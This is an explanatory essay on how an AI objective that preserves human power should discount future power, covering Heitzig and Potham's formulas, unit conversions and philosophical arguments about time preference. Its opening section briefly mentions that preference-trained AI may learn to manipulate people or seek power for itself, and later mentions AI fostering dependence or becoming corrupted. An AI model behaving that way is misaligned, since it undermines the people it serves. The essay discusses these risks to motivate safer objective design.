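# Choosing a discount rate for future human power in AI objectives

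## How an AI objective can score human power over time

A discount rate is the percentage by which a decision-maker reduces the weight of an outcome for each year it lies in the future. Governments use one to compare the cost of building a dam today with its benefits in fifty years. Designers of AI systems face a similar choice when they write an objective, which is a formula that ranks the futures a system could bring about. Some researchers propose an objective of protecting or increasing human power, meaning people's ability to attain many different possible goals. The designers must then decide how much human power in ten or a thousand years counts relative to human power today. A high discount rate leads the system to help people with what they can do this week, while a low one may lead it to delay that help so that people have more power later.

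### Why aim at power

Many methods for making an AI system helpful start from preferences. People compare the system's outputs, a model learns from the comparisons what they seem to like, and training pushes the system towards more of it. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) warns that a reward function may capture human values badly, that the values change over time, and that a system that optimises them may learn to manipulate people or to seek power for itself. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) adds that behaviour does not identify the preferences behind it, because many different sets of preferences fit the same actions.

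Money, health and free time help a person pursue most goals, so an AI can help someone by increasing their power without knowing which goal they have. The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* makes the boldest version of this claim, that a safe AI needs no detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us". Ellis and colleagues provide some small-scale practical evidence. They trained a coding assistant to write only the predictable stretches of a program and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In their study with 18 users, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time. The study concerned power over only the next few lines of code, so it has little bearing on power over decades.

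People also give up options on purpose when they marry, take out mortgages or have children, and an AI that only preserved their options would get in the way. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count only goals that a person could actually attain, so an option that the AI never lets anyone take up adds nothing to the score. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because someone who has just used up an option may still score lower afterwards. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) showed that an assistant which helps its user can also reduce a bystander's power. An objective for a whole population therefore needs a rule for combining individual scores.

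### From one goal to everyone's power

Suppose a person on a station platform can catch trains to eight towns, all of them sure to run. If we ignore travel time, Heitzig and Potham's measure gives this person log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power, one for each yes-or-no choice needed to pick out a town. If the railway closes the lines to four of the towns, the person has 2 bits left. A power of P bits equals 2^P effective options, which is the number of surely attainable goals that would give the same score.

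Empowerment, an older measure that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, is also expressed in bits. It is the largest amount of information that a person's next actions can carry about the state of the world some steps later. Heitzig and Potham object that being able to influence the state of the world does not mean being able to attain goals, and that empowerment ignores human error. An AI maximising it would give a person as many options as possible, even if that person chooses badly when there are many options.

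One way to score human power starts from a single goal, defined as a set of world states that a person might want. The AI has a world model, which predicts what follows from each action, and a model of how people behave when they pursue a given goal, including their mistakes. The person's capability for the goal is 1 if the present state already satisfies it. Otherwise, it is the expected capability one step later, multiplied by a factor γ_h between 0 and 1. A goal that a person will reach with probability p after exactly n steps thus has capability p × γ_h^n.

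One person's power is the base-2 logarithm of the sum, over all possible goals, of these capabilities raised to the power ζ. Heitzig and Potham require ζ above 1, so that a reliable option counts for more than two doubtful ones, and they argue for ζ = 2. If each of the eight trains ran only half the time, the eight squared capabilities would add up to 8 × ¼ = 2, and the traveller would have 1 bit instead of 3. One argument for ζ = 2 is symmetry. Someone who can choose freely among k outcomes has log₂ k bits, and with ζ = 2, someone whose outcome is drawn from the same k by an even lottery has −log₂ k bits.

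The result depends on the list of goals. A list with a thousand kinds of travel and three kinds of health would make the AI favor travel. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this distortion and sketch a variant in which each possible state of the world counts as one goal. This removes one arbitrary choice, but the designer still decides how finely the world model divides states.

The AI aggregates everyone's power at one moment by computing 2^(−ξI) for each person, where I is that person's power in bits, adding the results, and taking minus the logarithm of the total. The parameter ξ sets the aversion to inequality between people. With ξ = 1, two people at 3 bits each give an aggregate of 2 bits, while one person at 5 bits and another at 1 give only about 0.9. At that setting, no gain to one other person who starts with 1 bit can make up for taking someone's last bit away. Because the formula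 adds up shortfalls of power, the aggregate also falls by one bit whenever the number of equally powerful people doubles. A larger future population with the same power per head would therefore score lower than the present one.

### Power over time

The last step adds up all the moments of one possible future, from the present onwards, and then combines all the ways the future might go:

$$D = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma_r^{\,k} \cdot 2^{-\eta P_k}, \qquad L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[D^{\rho}\right]$$

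Here P_k is everyone's power k steps from now, D is the discounted sum for one possible future, and E is the average over the futures that the world model allows. L is the score that guides the AI. Three parameters shape it:

- γ_r, the AI's discount factor, multiplies the weight of a moment once for every step by which it lies in the future.
- η, the curvature, sets how fast the value of extra power falls as power rises, and with it the aversion to uneven power over time.
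- ρ sets the aversion to uncertainty. At ρ = 1 the AI takes a plain average, and only then can it compute L backwards, one step at a time.

The AI then chooses actions with odds that rise with L, and the parameter β_r sets how sharply they rise. Heitzig and Potham keep β_r finite because their measure may miss some aspect of power, and an AI that maximised the score without restraint could drive that aspect to an extreme.

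With η = 1, the term for each moment is one divided by the number of effective options. A moment at 1 bit contributes ½ to the sum, a moment at 3 bits ⅛, and a moment at 5 bits 1/32. The formula puts a minus sign in front of the logarithm, so a smaller sum means a better score. Raising a moment from 1 to 3 bits therefore lowers the sum four times as much as raising it from 3 to 5. But every further moment adds to the sum, so a history that stopped would score better than one that continued. A world model for this objective therefore has to represent extinction as a long run of moments without power, rather than ending the sum there.

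Heitzig and Potham derive the form of the objective from axioms, but the axioms leave three candidates: a plain discounted sum of bits, a version that favours uneven power over time, and the version above, which disfavours it. They choose the last one because they want the AI to even power out. The axioms also do not fix the value of γ_r; the one they call impatience only requires it to be below 1.

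They also describe an alternative in which the AI first sums each person's power over their lifetime and then sums across people. Each person would then have their own discount factor, which could take life expectancy into account. They prefer to sum across people first, partly because this gives a figure for humanity's power at each date, which makes generations comparable. A single γ_r then also covers both delays within one person's life and delays that shift the benefit to someone not yet born.

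### Two factors that are easy to confuse

γ_h and γ_r both discount the future. γ_h discounts a goal according to how long a person must wait to attain it, so it affects how much power that person has now. γ_r discounts later moments when the AI compares them with earlier ones.

Suppose γ_h = 0.99 and each of the eight train journeys takes 69 steps. Each capability falls to 0.99^69, which is almost exactly ½. The squares add up to 2, so the traveller has 1 bit, compared with 3 for instant arrival. The delay therefore removes 2 bits, the same loss as an even chance of cancellation. This loss doesn't depend on γ_r, so it is the same however much weight the AI gives to the future.

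Suppose the trains are instant again, but the railway will permanently close four lines 69 steps from now. The traveller has 3 bits of power until then and 2 bits afterwards. The weight the AI's objective gives to this loss depends on γ_r. The first step after the closure has about half the weight of the present if γ_r is 0.99, less than a thousandth if it is 0.9, and none if it is 0.

An AI with γ_r = 0 gives no weight to people's power after the moment it evaluates. It still looks ahead through γ_h, because present power consists of goals that people will attain later. Heitzig and Potham describe a case where a person wants the AI to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The AI can commit in advance to act on the first order, or to ask for confirmation one or more times and start over if the answers disagree. With γ_h = 0.99, acting on the first order gives the person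 a capability of 0.89 for each goal. Asking for confirmation once raises this to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the added delay. The AI therefore asks once, even with γ_r = 0.

Other objectives use one factor for both purposes. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) measure how much a person's present action influences a state some random number of steps ahead, then sum that influence over all later moments, using discounted weights. The same γ sets both the distribution of the number of steps and the weights. A designer therefore cannot make such an assistant give weight to people's influence next year without also making it count effects that take a year to arrive.

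### Factors, rates and horizons

Computer scientists usually state a discount as a factor per step, γ, while economists use a percentage per year. The half-life and the effective horizon help convert between the two. The half-life is the number of steps after which the weight has fallen to one half, which is 69 steps for γ = 0.99. The effective horizon is the sum of all the weights from now to infinity, 1/(1−γ), which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. At that discount, a constant level of power that lasted forever would count as much as the same level held for 100 steps without any discount.

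All of this is in steps, and a step can be anything. For γ = 0.99:

| Length of a step | Half-life | Effective horizon | Discount rate per year | Factor that would give 1% per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 69 seconds | 100 seconds | practically 100% | 0.9999999997 |
| One day | 69 days | 100 days | 97% | 0.999972 |
| One month | 5.7 years | 8.3 years | 11% | 0.99916 |
| One year | 69 years | 100 years | 1% | 0.99 |

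The same discount factor can describe an AI that looks less than two minutes ahead or one that looks a century ahead, depending on the length of each time step, so the factor alone doesn't determine how far-sighted a system is. Different factors can also describe the same patience. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) gives a horizon of 100 trading days for a portfolio adjusted daily at γ = 0.99, and 20 weeks for one adjusted weekly at γ = 0.95. These horizons are equal because a week has five trading days.

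*Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) points out that as a system's time steps get shorter, its horizon in real time shrinks towards zero if γ stays the same. The paper's remedy is to raise γ to the power of the new step length, measured in old steps, so that a step half as long gets the square root of the old factor. Heitzig and Potham's objective needs this correction for both γ_r and γ_h. If a designer switches from daily to hourly steps, leaving γ_r unchanged makes the AI short-sighted, and leaving γ_h unchanged makes people appear to lose power. At γ_h = 0.99 and ζ = 2, the delay penalty for a goal one day away rises from 0.03 to 0.7 bits.

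Slow processes modeled in short steps need discount factors very close to 1. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an industrial process with hourly steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, and arrives at γ ≈ 0.999998, or about 0.982 per year. Heitzig and Potham used 0.99 for both factors in their 2025 experiment. This is lower than the hourly figure, but their steps were moves in a small grid with a locked door. They chose 0.99 to make the AI far-sighted within that game, not to express a view about the year 2100.

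Small differences in the yearly discount rate have large effects over long periods. At 1% a year, human power ten years from now has 90% of the weight of power today, and power a thousand years from now has about 1/23,000 of that weight. At 0.1% a year, power a thousand years from now still has 37% of the weight of power today.

### What goes into the rate

Economists who appraise public projects split the discount rate into parts, a practice that goes back to Frank Ramsey's work on saving in 1928. The same split works for human power:

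discount rate = δ + μ + a term for diminishing marginal value, which depends on g

Pure time preference, δ, is above zero only if power matters less because it comes later, all else equal. The hazard rate, μ, is the yearly chance that what the AI values will end, through extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Diminishing marginal value means that one more option is worth less to someone who already has many. Its effect on the discount rate depends on g, the yearly growth of people's effective options, and on the curvature η. If people are losing power, g is negative and the term lowers the discount rate. For rates of a few per cent, adding the parts is close enough to the exact calculation, which multiplies the corresponding factors.

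Whether lateness matters in itself is an ethical question, while the hazard rate is a forecast. The growth term combines a forecast of g with a judgement about the value of additional options.

They also belong in different places in the objective. Pure time preference goes into γ_r, the weight on time. The hazard goes into the world model as the probability of a particular event. For example, Heitzig and Potham suggest adding to the world model a small chance at every step that the AI stops working or becomes corrupted, so that the AI avoids making people depend on it. An AI can plan around a danger in its world model and try to reduce it, but if the danger is included in γ_r instead, it becomes a constant that no action changes. Diminishing value needs no separate rate, because the shape of 2^(−ηP) already produces it.

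A designer who overlooks this will count the same reason twice. Suppose she settles on a total discount of 3% a year, with 1% for the hazard, 2% for diminishing value and nothing for lateness, and writes the whole 3% into γ_r. If the world model already contains the 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and the curvature already accounts for the 2%, the AI will in effect discount at about 6%. Additional options a century from now would then weigh about 0.2% as much as they would today, instead of the roughly 5% she intended. To get the 3% she wanted, she would have needed to set γ_r as close to 1 as the formula allows.

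## The case for giving future human power full weight

Most moral philosophers think society should not discount welfare, meaning how well people's lives go, merely because it comes later. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), describes them as "nearly unanimous in rejecting" a positive rate of pure time preference for society. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, quotes the remark before arguing against the majority. The majority view would support a designer who gives lateness no weight of its own when valuing human power, but an argument about welfare may not hold for power.

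### From Sidgwick to Ramsey

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) argued that a prudent person cares equally about every part of their own life: "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". They may still prefer a present good because it is more certain, or care more about a week in ten years' time than about this week because they will have more means of happiness or a greater capacity for it by then. Sidgwick denied only that the date itself is a reason to care more or less. He added that one person's good matters as much as another's, and concluded that the time at which people live cannot change the value of their happiness.

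In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender finds a similar idea in an 1871 work by the economist William Stanley Jevons. Suppose someone has two pieces of cake and can eat both today or keep one for tomorrow. Jevons multiplied the extra pleasure from a piece by the probability of getting to enjoy it, and then by a factor for how much the person cares about later pleasures. He accepted the pleasure and the probability as proper reasons for eating sooner, but thought the last factor would be 1 for anyone of "perfect good sense and foresight".

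Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination, though he also worked out what a positive rate would do. At about ¾% a year, an enjoyment counts roughly twice as much as the same enjoyment a century later. Three years earlier, in a talk to friends, he had said nearly the opposite, that the eventual death of the world was so far off that its present value was "almost nothing". Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, accepts the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's view that Ramsey gave his personal discount rate in the talk and the rate for a whole society in the paper. An AI that acts for a population is choosing for a society, so the paper is the better guide.

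### Separating time from what goes with it

The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit made the fullest case in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), which builds on Parfit's earlier essay *Energy Policy and the Further Future*. They ask whether each reason people give for discounting depends on the date. To test a reason, they consider a late effect to which it doesn't apply. If there is then no ground for discounting that effect, the reason was about something other than time.

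Forecasts about distant years are more often wrong, so a planner should trust them less, but some late effects are nearly certain. If an AI permanently sells a town's water rights, the town will lack them in eighty years as surely as next year, so uncertainty is no reason to treat the later loss as smaller. Later people may also be richer, which would make an extra option matter less to them. But if they are poorer, the same reasoning favours giving them more weight, while a fixed yearly discount makes the AI give them less.

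Economists also defend discounting by appealing to opportunity cost, the return that people forgo when a benefit arrives later. Someone who learns to read this year can start learning a trade next year, so an early lesson is worth more than a late one. In an objective for human power, the AI's forecast already includes this advantage, because its world model predicts the options that the trade will bring. The advantage is also absent when people use up a benefit that they can't reinvest, such as the enjoyment of beautiful countryside in Parfit's example.

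We usually know less about people who live far away and find it harder to help them, as with people who will live far in the future. Yet nobody proposes to discount distant people's interests by some percentage per mile, and Cowen and Parfit see no better case for a percentage per year. The philosopher Simon Caney, whom Lloyd quotes, compares discrimination by date of birth with discrimination by race, gender or class.

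This method works against the reasons people have so far offered for discounting, but it can't rule out that nearness in time matters in itself, as many people think kinship does. John Broome, in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, shares the majority's doubts about discounting but admits that philosophers mostly treat impartiality as the default and offer little justification for it.

Public opinion doesn't settle the matter either. In a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, which Lloyd reviews, 64% of respondents rated a death from pollution next year and one in a hundred years as equally bad. But when asked how many lives a programme would have to save in a hundred years to match 100 lives saved this year, the median respondent answered 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. Frederick warned that the question itself may suggest that future lives should count for less. Respondents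 may also, he noted, have doubted whether the later rescue would happen, and any discount for that doubt would be for risk rather than for delay.

Cowen asks us to compare two worlds in which the same people have equally good lives, but one person lives at a later date in the second world, which a clinic could bring about by freezing an embryo. Someone who discounts later lives has to call the second world worse, although it is worse for nobody. Broome finds this argument weak, because anyone willing to discount later lives will probably accept that result.

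Broome puts more trust in an objection about standpoints. If lives count for less the further they are from now, their value depends on when someone assesses them. At a discount rate of 1% a year, an AI deciding in 2026 gives a loss of power in 2096 about half the weight of the same loss in 2026, while an AI deciding in 2096 gives the 2096 loss full weight, though the loss is the same. The discounter could avoid this by fixing the weights by calendar date, but then people in 1826 would count about seven times as much as people in 2026, and he doubts that anyone would accept this.

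Heitzig and Potham's objective restarts the discount at each moment, so the objection applies to it. The practical damage is limited because a constant γ_r keeps the relative weight of any two future years the same, so the AI would not reverse its plans merely because time had passed. But it would accept losses for people in 2096 that it would refuse if it were deciding in 2096.

### What a small rate does over centuries

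At a discount rate of 1% a year, human power in 500 years counts for about 0.7% as much as power today. At the same rate, with ξ and η both at 1, an AI following Heitzig and Potham's objective would let 20,000 people a thousand years from now lose their last bit of power for a year rather than let one person lose theirs for a year today.

Higher rates give such results much sooner. Parfit points out that at 5%, an effect next year counts for more than a thousand times as much as the same effect in 200 years. He and Cowen also ask the reader to imagine learning at 21 that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. Even at 1% a year, someone making a decision in Cleopatra's time would have given that death less than a five-hundred-millionth of the weight of a death in their own day.

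Weights this small can be justified. Most defenders of a zero rate accept extinction risk as a reason to discount, and a 1% yearly chance of extinction would rightly produce weights just as small, because there would probably be nobody left to lose anything. The results are hard to defend when the 20,000 people are certain to exist and get less weight only because of when they live. Someone who believes in pure time preference can make the results less extreme by choosing a much lower rate, but would still have to explain why the date matters at all.

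A discount also gives unequal weight to people who are alive at the same time. Crooked Timber's *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) calculates that at 3%, with 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of people over 50 counts twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's. Heitzig and Potham's γ_r applies to moments rather than to people, so a mother of 50 and her daughter of 25 have equal weight today. But the mother turns 60 in 10 years and the daughter in 35, so at 3% the daughter's power at 60 has less than half the weight of her mother's at 60.

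### Testing an objective for impartiality

Broome calls a ranking impartial if people could exchange their levels of wellbeing without changing the overall value. The same test can be applied to the power of two generations. Suppose they live 25 years apart, one has 1 bit and the other 3 bits, and η is 1. Without a discount, they contribute ½ + ⅛ = 0.625 to the sum D, whichever generation comes first. A discount rate of 1% a year cuts the later generation's contribution to 78%. The sum is then 0.60 if the later generation has 3 bits and 0.51 if it has 1 bit. The AI prefers the smaller sum, so it prefers the future in which the later generation has less power.

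Heitzig and Potham adopt an impatience axiom, which keeps γ_r below 1, so moving power to an earlier moment always improves the score. They give no specific argument for the axiom and describe the group it belongs to as mostly standard. They do not need it to keep the sum finite, because they assume a world model that always ends. If the future is endless, the sum may be infinite, and some economists discount for that reason.

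An objective can pass the test and still value one more option differently for the two generations. At η = 1 and without a discount, an extra option does more good for whichever generation has fewer options. Broome calls this difference discounting at the margin and distinguishes it from pure discounting, which gives later people less weight regardless of what they have.

### If power matters for its own sake

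Whether these arguments carry over to human power depends on why power matters, which Heitzig and Potham leave open. They write that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can defend a duty to empower others, and so can people who start from duties or virtues. In 2025 they called power "essential for wellbeing", which suggests that it matters as a means to wellbeing. Their 2026 measure is inspired by the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, and so treats power as itself part of a good life.

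If so, the argument extends easily from welfare to power. People born in 2200 will care about running their own lives as much as people do today, and a lost option will restrict them just as much. Sidgwick said explicitly that his principle about time applies not only to pleasure but to any good that consists of parts spread over the moments of a life. Human power, as Heitzig and Potham add it up, is such a good, so δ is then zero for power.

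Sidgwick would have rejected the premise that power matters as an end. He considered a man who would rather be poor and free than live in luxury as a servant, and concluded that, on calm reflection, only the happiness freedom brings can justify the importance we give it. His argument appeals to readers' own judgement, though, and he admitted that educated people often value knowledge and art apart from any pleasure. Designers of AI systems have to take a position on a similar case, because an AI could keep future people comfortable while making all their decisions for them. A designer who thinks those people would have lost something, even if they never felt the loss, is treating power as an end.

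### If power is a means to welfare

A designer who agrees with Sidgwick about freedom should treat options somewhat as economists treat rice or wine. In *Discounting the Future*, Broome (1994) argues that economists and philosophers often misunderstand each other because economists discount commodities while philosophers are thinking of wellbeing. It is consistent to discount commodities without discounting wellbeing. An extra sack of rice usually adds less to the welfare of people who already have plenty, so if later people have more, later rice deserves less weight even if their welfare gets full weight.

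On this view, the discount rate for power should depend on how the welfare that an option brings changes over time. The rate is positive if that welfare falls from year to year and negative if it rises, for instance because people learn to make better use of their options. δ remains zero because an option isn't discounted merely for coming later. Designers usually turn to power because they can't measure welfare reliably, so they will often have no evidence of a trend in either direction. In that case, equal weight is the natural starting point.

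It is a mistake to discount both the options and the welfare they produce. Suppose the welfare from one more option falls by 1.5% a year. An option in fifty years then brings 47% of the welfare it would bring today, and weighting it at 47% fully accounts for the decline. If the designer also discounts the welfare itself by 1.5% a year, the weight drops to 22%, and the only reason for the second reduction is that the welfare comes later.

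She might make this mistake by using a market interest rate. Ramsey explained why such a rate is no guide to δ. A person who can borrow and lend at 3% will be equally pleased with £100 now and £103 in a year, however much they value later happiness. Market prices also show only how each person trades one good for another, as Broome stresses. They don't show how a loss to one person compares with a gain to someone else, which an AI has to judge when it asks living people to give up options for people not yet born.

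Treating power as a means can also disadvantage future people. Sidgwick held that if one person gets more happiness than another from the same means, the first should have them, however unequal the result. A generation that would be content with few options could therefore be left with few, even though its welfare was given full weight.

### If power is a claim that living people hold

Power may also matter as a claim people have on the systems that act for them, like the claim clients have on their lawyer. Heitzig and Potham come close to this view when they appeal to minimal individual rights to defend their strong aversion to inequality. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that philosophers may agree on a zero rate partly because they neglect agent-relative reasons, which depend on the agent's relationship to those affected. Special concern for the living,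 a main argument for favouring nearer power, is one such reason.

Even so, a special claim for people alive today would not justify a yearly discount rate. If only they have the claim, their power keeps its full weight for as long as they live, and the power of a child born next year has none. The share of the population that the AI protects would fall slowly at first and reach zero after roughly 120 years. A discount of 1% a year would give far more weight to the power of next year's child and less to the power of living people in their old age.

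The line between living and future people also shifts over time. As Crooked Timber points out, many of today's children will still be alive in 2100, alongside people whose lives will reach well into the next century. An AI still running in 2060 will act for people born in 2040, who will then have the same claim on it as anyone has now. What it does before 2040 may determine how much power is left for them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The act harms the child even though the child had no claims when the glass was left there. If an AI can wrong people in this way before they are born, their claims count in full from the start, and δ is zero for everyone who will live under the system.

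## The case for giving nearer human power more weight

Heitzig and Potham's objective gives later moments less weight than earlier ones, and they prove that their axioms require this. Because one of those axioms already contains the result, the proof is not the powerful argument for a positive δ that it would be if the axioms were neutral about timing.

### What the impatience axiom does

The proof starts from two requirements. A history's score must depend only on the level of human power at each moment, and moments when two histories have the same level must not affect which one scores higher. Together with continuity, these requirements imply that the score depends on a sum of separate contributions, one from each moment. The contributions could still depend on the date in any way. For example, the tenth moment might count twice as much as the ninth, and the eleventh half as much as the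 tenth.

An axiom called prefix independence removes this freedom. It requires the AI's ranking of two histories to stay the same when we add the same opening moment to both. The new moment pushes all the others back by one place, so the ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if each place's weight is the same fixed multiple of the weight before it. Heitzig and Potham take this step from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who published it in 1960. The multiple, γ_r, has to be positive because more power must always improve the score, but it could be 0.9, 1 or 1.1.

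Only the impatience axiom requires γ_r to be below 1. Suppose that of two neighbouring moments, the one with less human power contributes a to the score and the one with more contributes b. The pair is worth b + γ_r·a if the better moment comes first and a + γ_r·b if it comes second. The axiom requires the first order to be worth more. The difference is (1 − γ_r)(b − a), which is positive exactly when γ_r is below 1. A designer who replaced the axiom with one under which the order makes no difference would get γ_r = 1 from the same proof, without contradicting the other axioms.

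Prefix independence doesn't justify giving nearer power more weight. It requires only a constant discount rate, and *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* points out that zero is a constant rate too. Callender doubts that rationality requires prefix independence at all. Over three days, someone may prefer eating fish, vegetables, fish to vegetables, fish, vegetables, but reverse that preference after a day of fish because they dislike having it two days in a row. People's preferences about power could also depend on what came before, so that a year at 2 bits would be a setback after a year at 3 bits but an improvement after a year at 1.

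Heitzig and Potham assume that every history ends, except in their analysis of an off switch. There, once a person has destroyed the AI, the model stays in the same state forever, and the scores contain the factor 1/(1 − γ_r), which is undefined at γ_r = 1. A rule they suggest for limiting the AI's actions contains the same factor, because it compares the expected future with today's level of power continuing forever. So a designer who wants to use these parts of their work and weight near and distant power equally has to deal with endless futures.

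### Futures without end

Koopmans also studied how to rank such futures, and showed that any ranking that meets two conditions favours earlier generations. The first is that a future ranks higher than another if it is at least as good for every generation and better for some. The second is that very small changes in what generations have do not cause jumps in the ranking. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, called the result "a crushing answer" to those who want to treat all generations alike.

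Suppose that in future A, generations alternate forever between 3 bits of power and 1 bit. Future B is the same, except that the second generation has 3 bits instead of 1. B is better for one generation and worse for none, so it should rank higher. But both futures contain infinitely many 3s and infinitely many 1s, so we can turn A into B by changing which generation gets which level. If it makes no difference which generation gets which level, A and B are equally good, which contradicts ranking B higher.

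A defender of equal treatment can answer this example by allowing exchanges only among a finite number of generations. But in 1965 the economist Peter Diamond showed that even this weaker demand conflicts with the two properties Koopmans wanted. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped the condition about small changes and proved that no formula can give every endless future a number while respecting both equal treatment and improvements for single generations. They construct a pair of futures for each real number between 0 and 1, and each pair would have to occupy its own separate stretch of the number line. This is impossible because the line has room for only as many separate stretches as there are fractions, and there are far more real numbers than fractions. The theorem matters for AI because an objective is a formula that gives futures numbers.

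The designer could compare endless futures without a discount, but each method has a drawback. She could use the long-run average of power. A future in which people have nothing for a million years and 3 bits from then on has the same average as one with 3 bits from the start, so the AI would be indifferent to anything that happens in a finite time. Or she could use overtaking, which ranks one future above another if its running total of power moves ahead at some point and stays ahead. Overtaking fully counts a change that affects only one generation, but it leaves some pairs of futures unranked. If one future brings successive generations 2, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1 bits and so on, and another brings them 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 and so on, the lead changes with every generation. The AI would then need another rule to choose between them.

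Heitzig and Potham's sum D has a version of the problem. With γ_r = 1 and a constant level of power, each moment adds the same amount, so D is infinite whether people have 1 bit of power forever or 10 bits. But if the number of effective options grows by 2% a year and the curvature η is 1, the yearly terms shrink and add up to 51 times the first term, so the AI can compare endless futures without a discount.

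If the world model has no end, these results are a reason to want γ_r below 1, but not noticeably below 1. A δ of 0.0000001% a year satisfies Koopmans's conditions just as well as 3% does, and it reduces the weight of power a thousand years from now by only a millionth. Koopmans did not treat his theorem as a moral argument for favouring the present. Arrow reports that Koopmans held on to "an ethical preference for neutrality" between generations.

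### How much the present should give up

Arrow objected to equal weights on more practical grounds. He imagined a world in which each generation receives the same supply of perishable goods, and only the first can invest. For each unit it gives up, every later generation gets a small extra amount. If all generations count equally, the first generation's loss is finite and the total gain is infinite, so it should invest more however much it has already given up. An AI with an objective for human power could face the same kind of choice, for example between helping people today and building something that gives everyone after them a few more options.

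The opportunity in this story is artificial, so Arrow also considered one that is open to every generation. Each unit of capital produces an income of α a year, which people can consume or reinvest. Arrow used θ for how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. Without pure time preference, the best plan lets consumption grow at the rate α/θ. Capital has to grow at the same rate, so people must save α/θ out of every α they earn. That is a share of 1/θ, regardless of the return on capital. Arrow thought that realistic values of θ were 1.5 or less, which means saving at least two thirds of all income. He called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation" and concluded that δ must be positive, very tentatively about 1% a year. With economic growth of 1.2% to 2%, his full discount rate came to roughly 3% to 4%.

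The argument depends heavily on θ. At θ = 4, again with no pure time preference, the same formula gives a recommended saving rate of a quarter of income. In the objective for human power, the curvature η has the same role as θ, so a designer who thinks the AI demands too much of living people can raise η. Doing so also makes the AI give more weight to evening out power over time, so she should raise η only if she believes that evenness deserves the extra weight.

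A δ of 1% only modestly lowers the high saving rate that led Arrow to propose it. With pure time preference, the share of income saved becomes (1 − δ/α)/θ, where α is the return on capital. If capital returns 5% a year and θ is 1.5, a δ of 1% lowers saving from 67% of income to 53%. Lowering it to 20% would take a δ of 3.5%, which would give power two hundred years from now about a thousandth of the weight of power today.

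Parfit's more basic reply was that we can limit how much each generation has to give up for later ones without thinking that later people matter less. Suppose an AI can protect either 1,000 people from losing most of their power in 50 years or 5,000 people in 250 years, and both options require the same sacrifice from people alive today. A discount rate of 1% favours the smaller group, but concern about excessive sacrifice gives no reason to prefer it. John Rawls shared that concern but rejected pure time preference, and instead proposed a separate principle for how much each generation should save for the next.

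The case for limiting the sacrifice is stronger when an AI is involved, because the AI might impose on people a sacrifice that savers choose for themselves. Heitzig and Potham mention that designers could use long-term power as a condition on the AI's actions instead of having the AI maximise it. A similar condition could protect living people by forbidding the AI to push anyone's present power below a set level for the sake of later gains. This would address the complaint directly, without changing the weights on future people.

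### Special concern for people who are near in time

At the end of his lecture, Arrow offered a different justification for δ. He thought that morality may require us to treat all generations alike, but that people need not comply fully because they also have obligations to themselves. Each generation may therefore give its own welfare extra weight while treating all distant generations alike. No generation can bind the next, so each chooses how much to save while expecting its successors to favour themselves too. Arrow notes that, under fairly common assumptions, the outcome looks as if everyone had discounted at a constant rate.

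This explains how a society might come to behave as if it had a positive δ. It is less convincing as a reason to write a positive δ into an AI that runs for centuries, because such an AI could carry out a plan that no single generation can. If each generation resets the AI's objective, Arrow's situation returns, but the resetting then produces the discount, so the designer does not need to add another.

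Lloyd goes furthest in claiming that nearness in time matters in itself. In his main example, someone must spend the rest of her life in a bunker with two armed missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other will destroy a town of 6,000 in seventy years. She can stop only one. Many of the people Lloyd asked thought she should save the 5,000, and he takes this to show that we have stronger duties to people who are nearer in time. Any constant discount rate δ above about 0.26% a year also favors saving the 5,000.

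The example deserves some weight, but Lloyd collected the answers in conversation and reports no numbers. The people he asked may also have assumed that someone else would disarm the second missile within seventy years, even though he asked them to hold everything else equal.

Lloyd also thinks sharing responsibility for the same stretch of the future creates a tie between people, somewhat like friendship, which might explain why nearness matters. The woman in the bunker and the people living in the first town in five days' time can still influence almost all the same events, but seventy years of those events will be in the past by the time the second missile fires. Lloyd admits he has no general definition of how much two people's responsibilities overlap. His argument also covers only people who can have moral duties, so it would not strengthen our duties to today's infants, whom most people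 would want an AI to protect first. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, also appeal to overlapping concern, along with equality and special duties, to argue that our concern for future wellbeing should decline with time.

Mogensen starts from family ties. Most people think it is permissible to care more about closer relatives. The next generation consists of our children and the one after that of our grandchildren, so later generations are more distant relatives, and our concern may decline from one generation to the next.

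### Why this concern levels off

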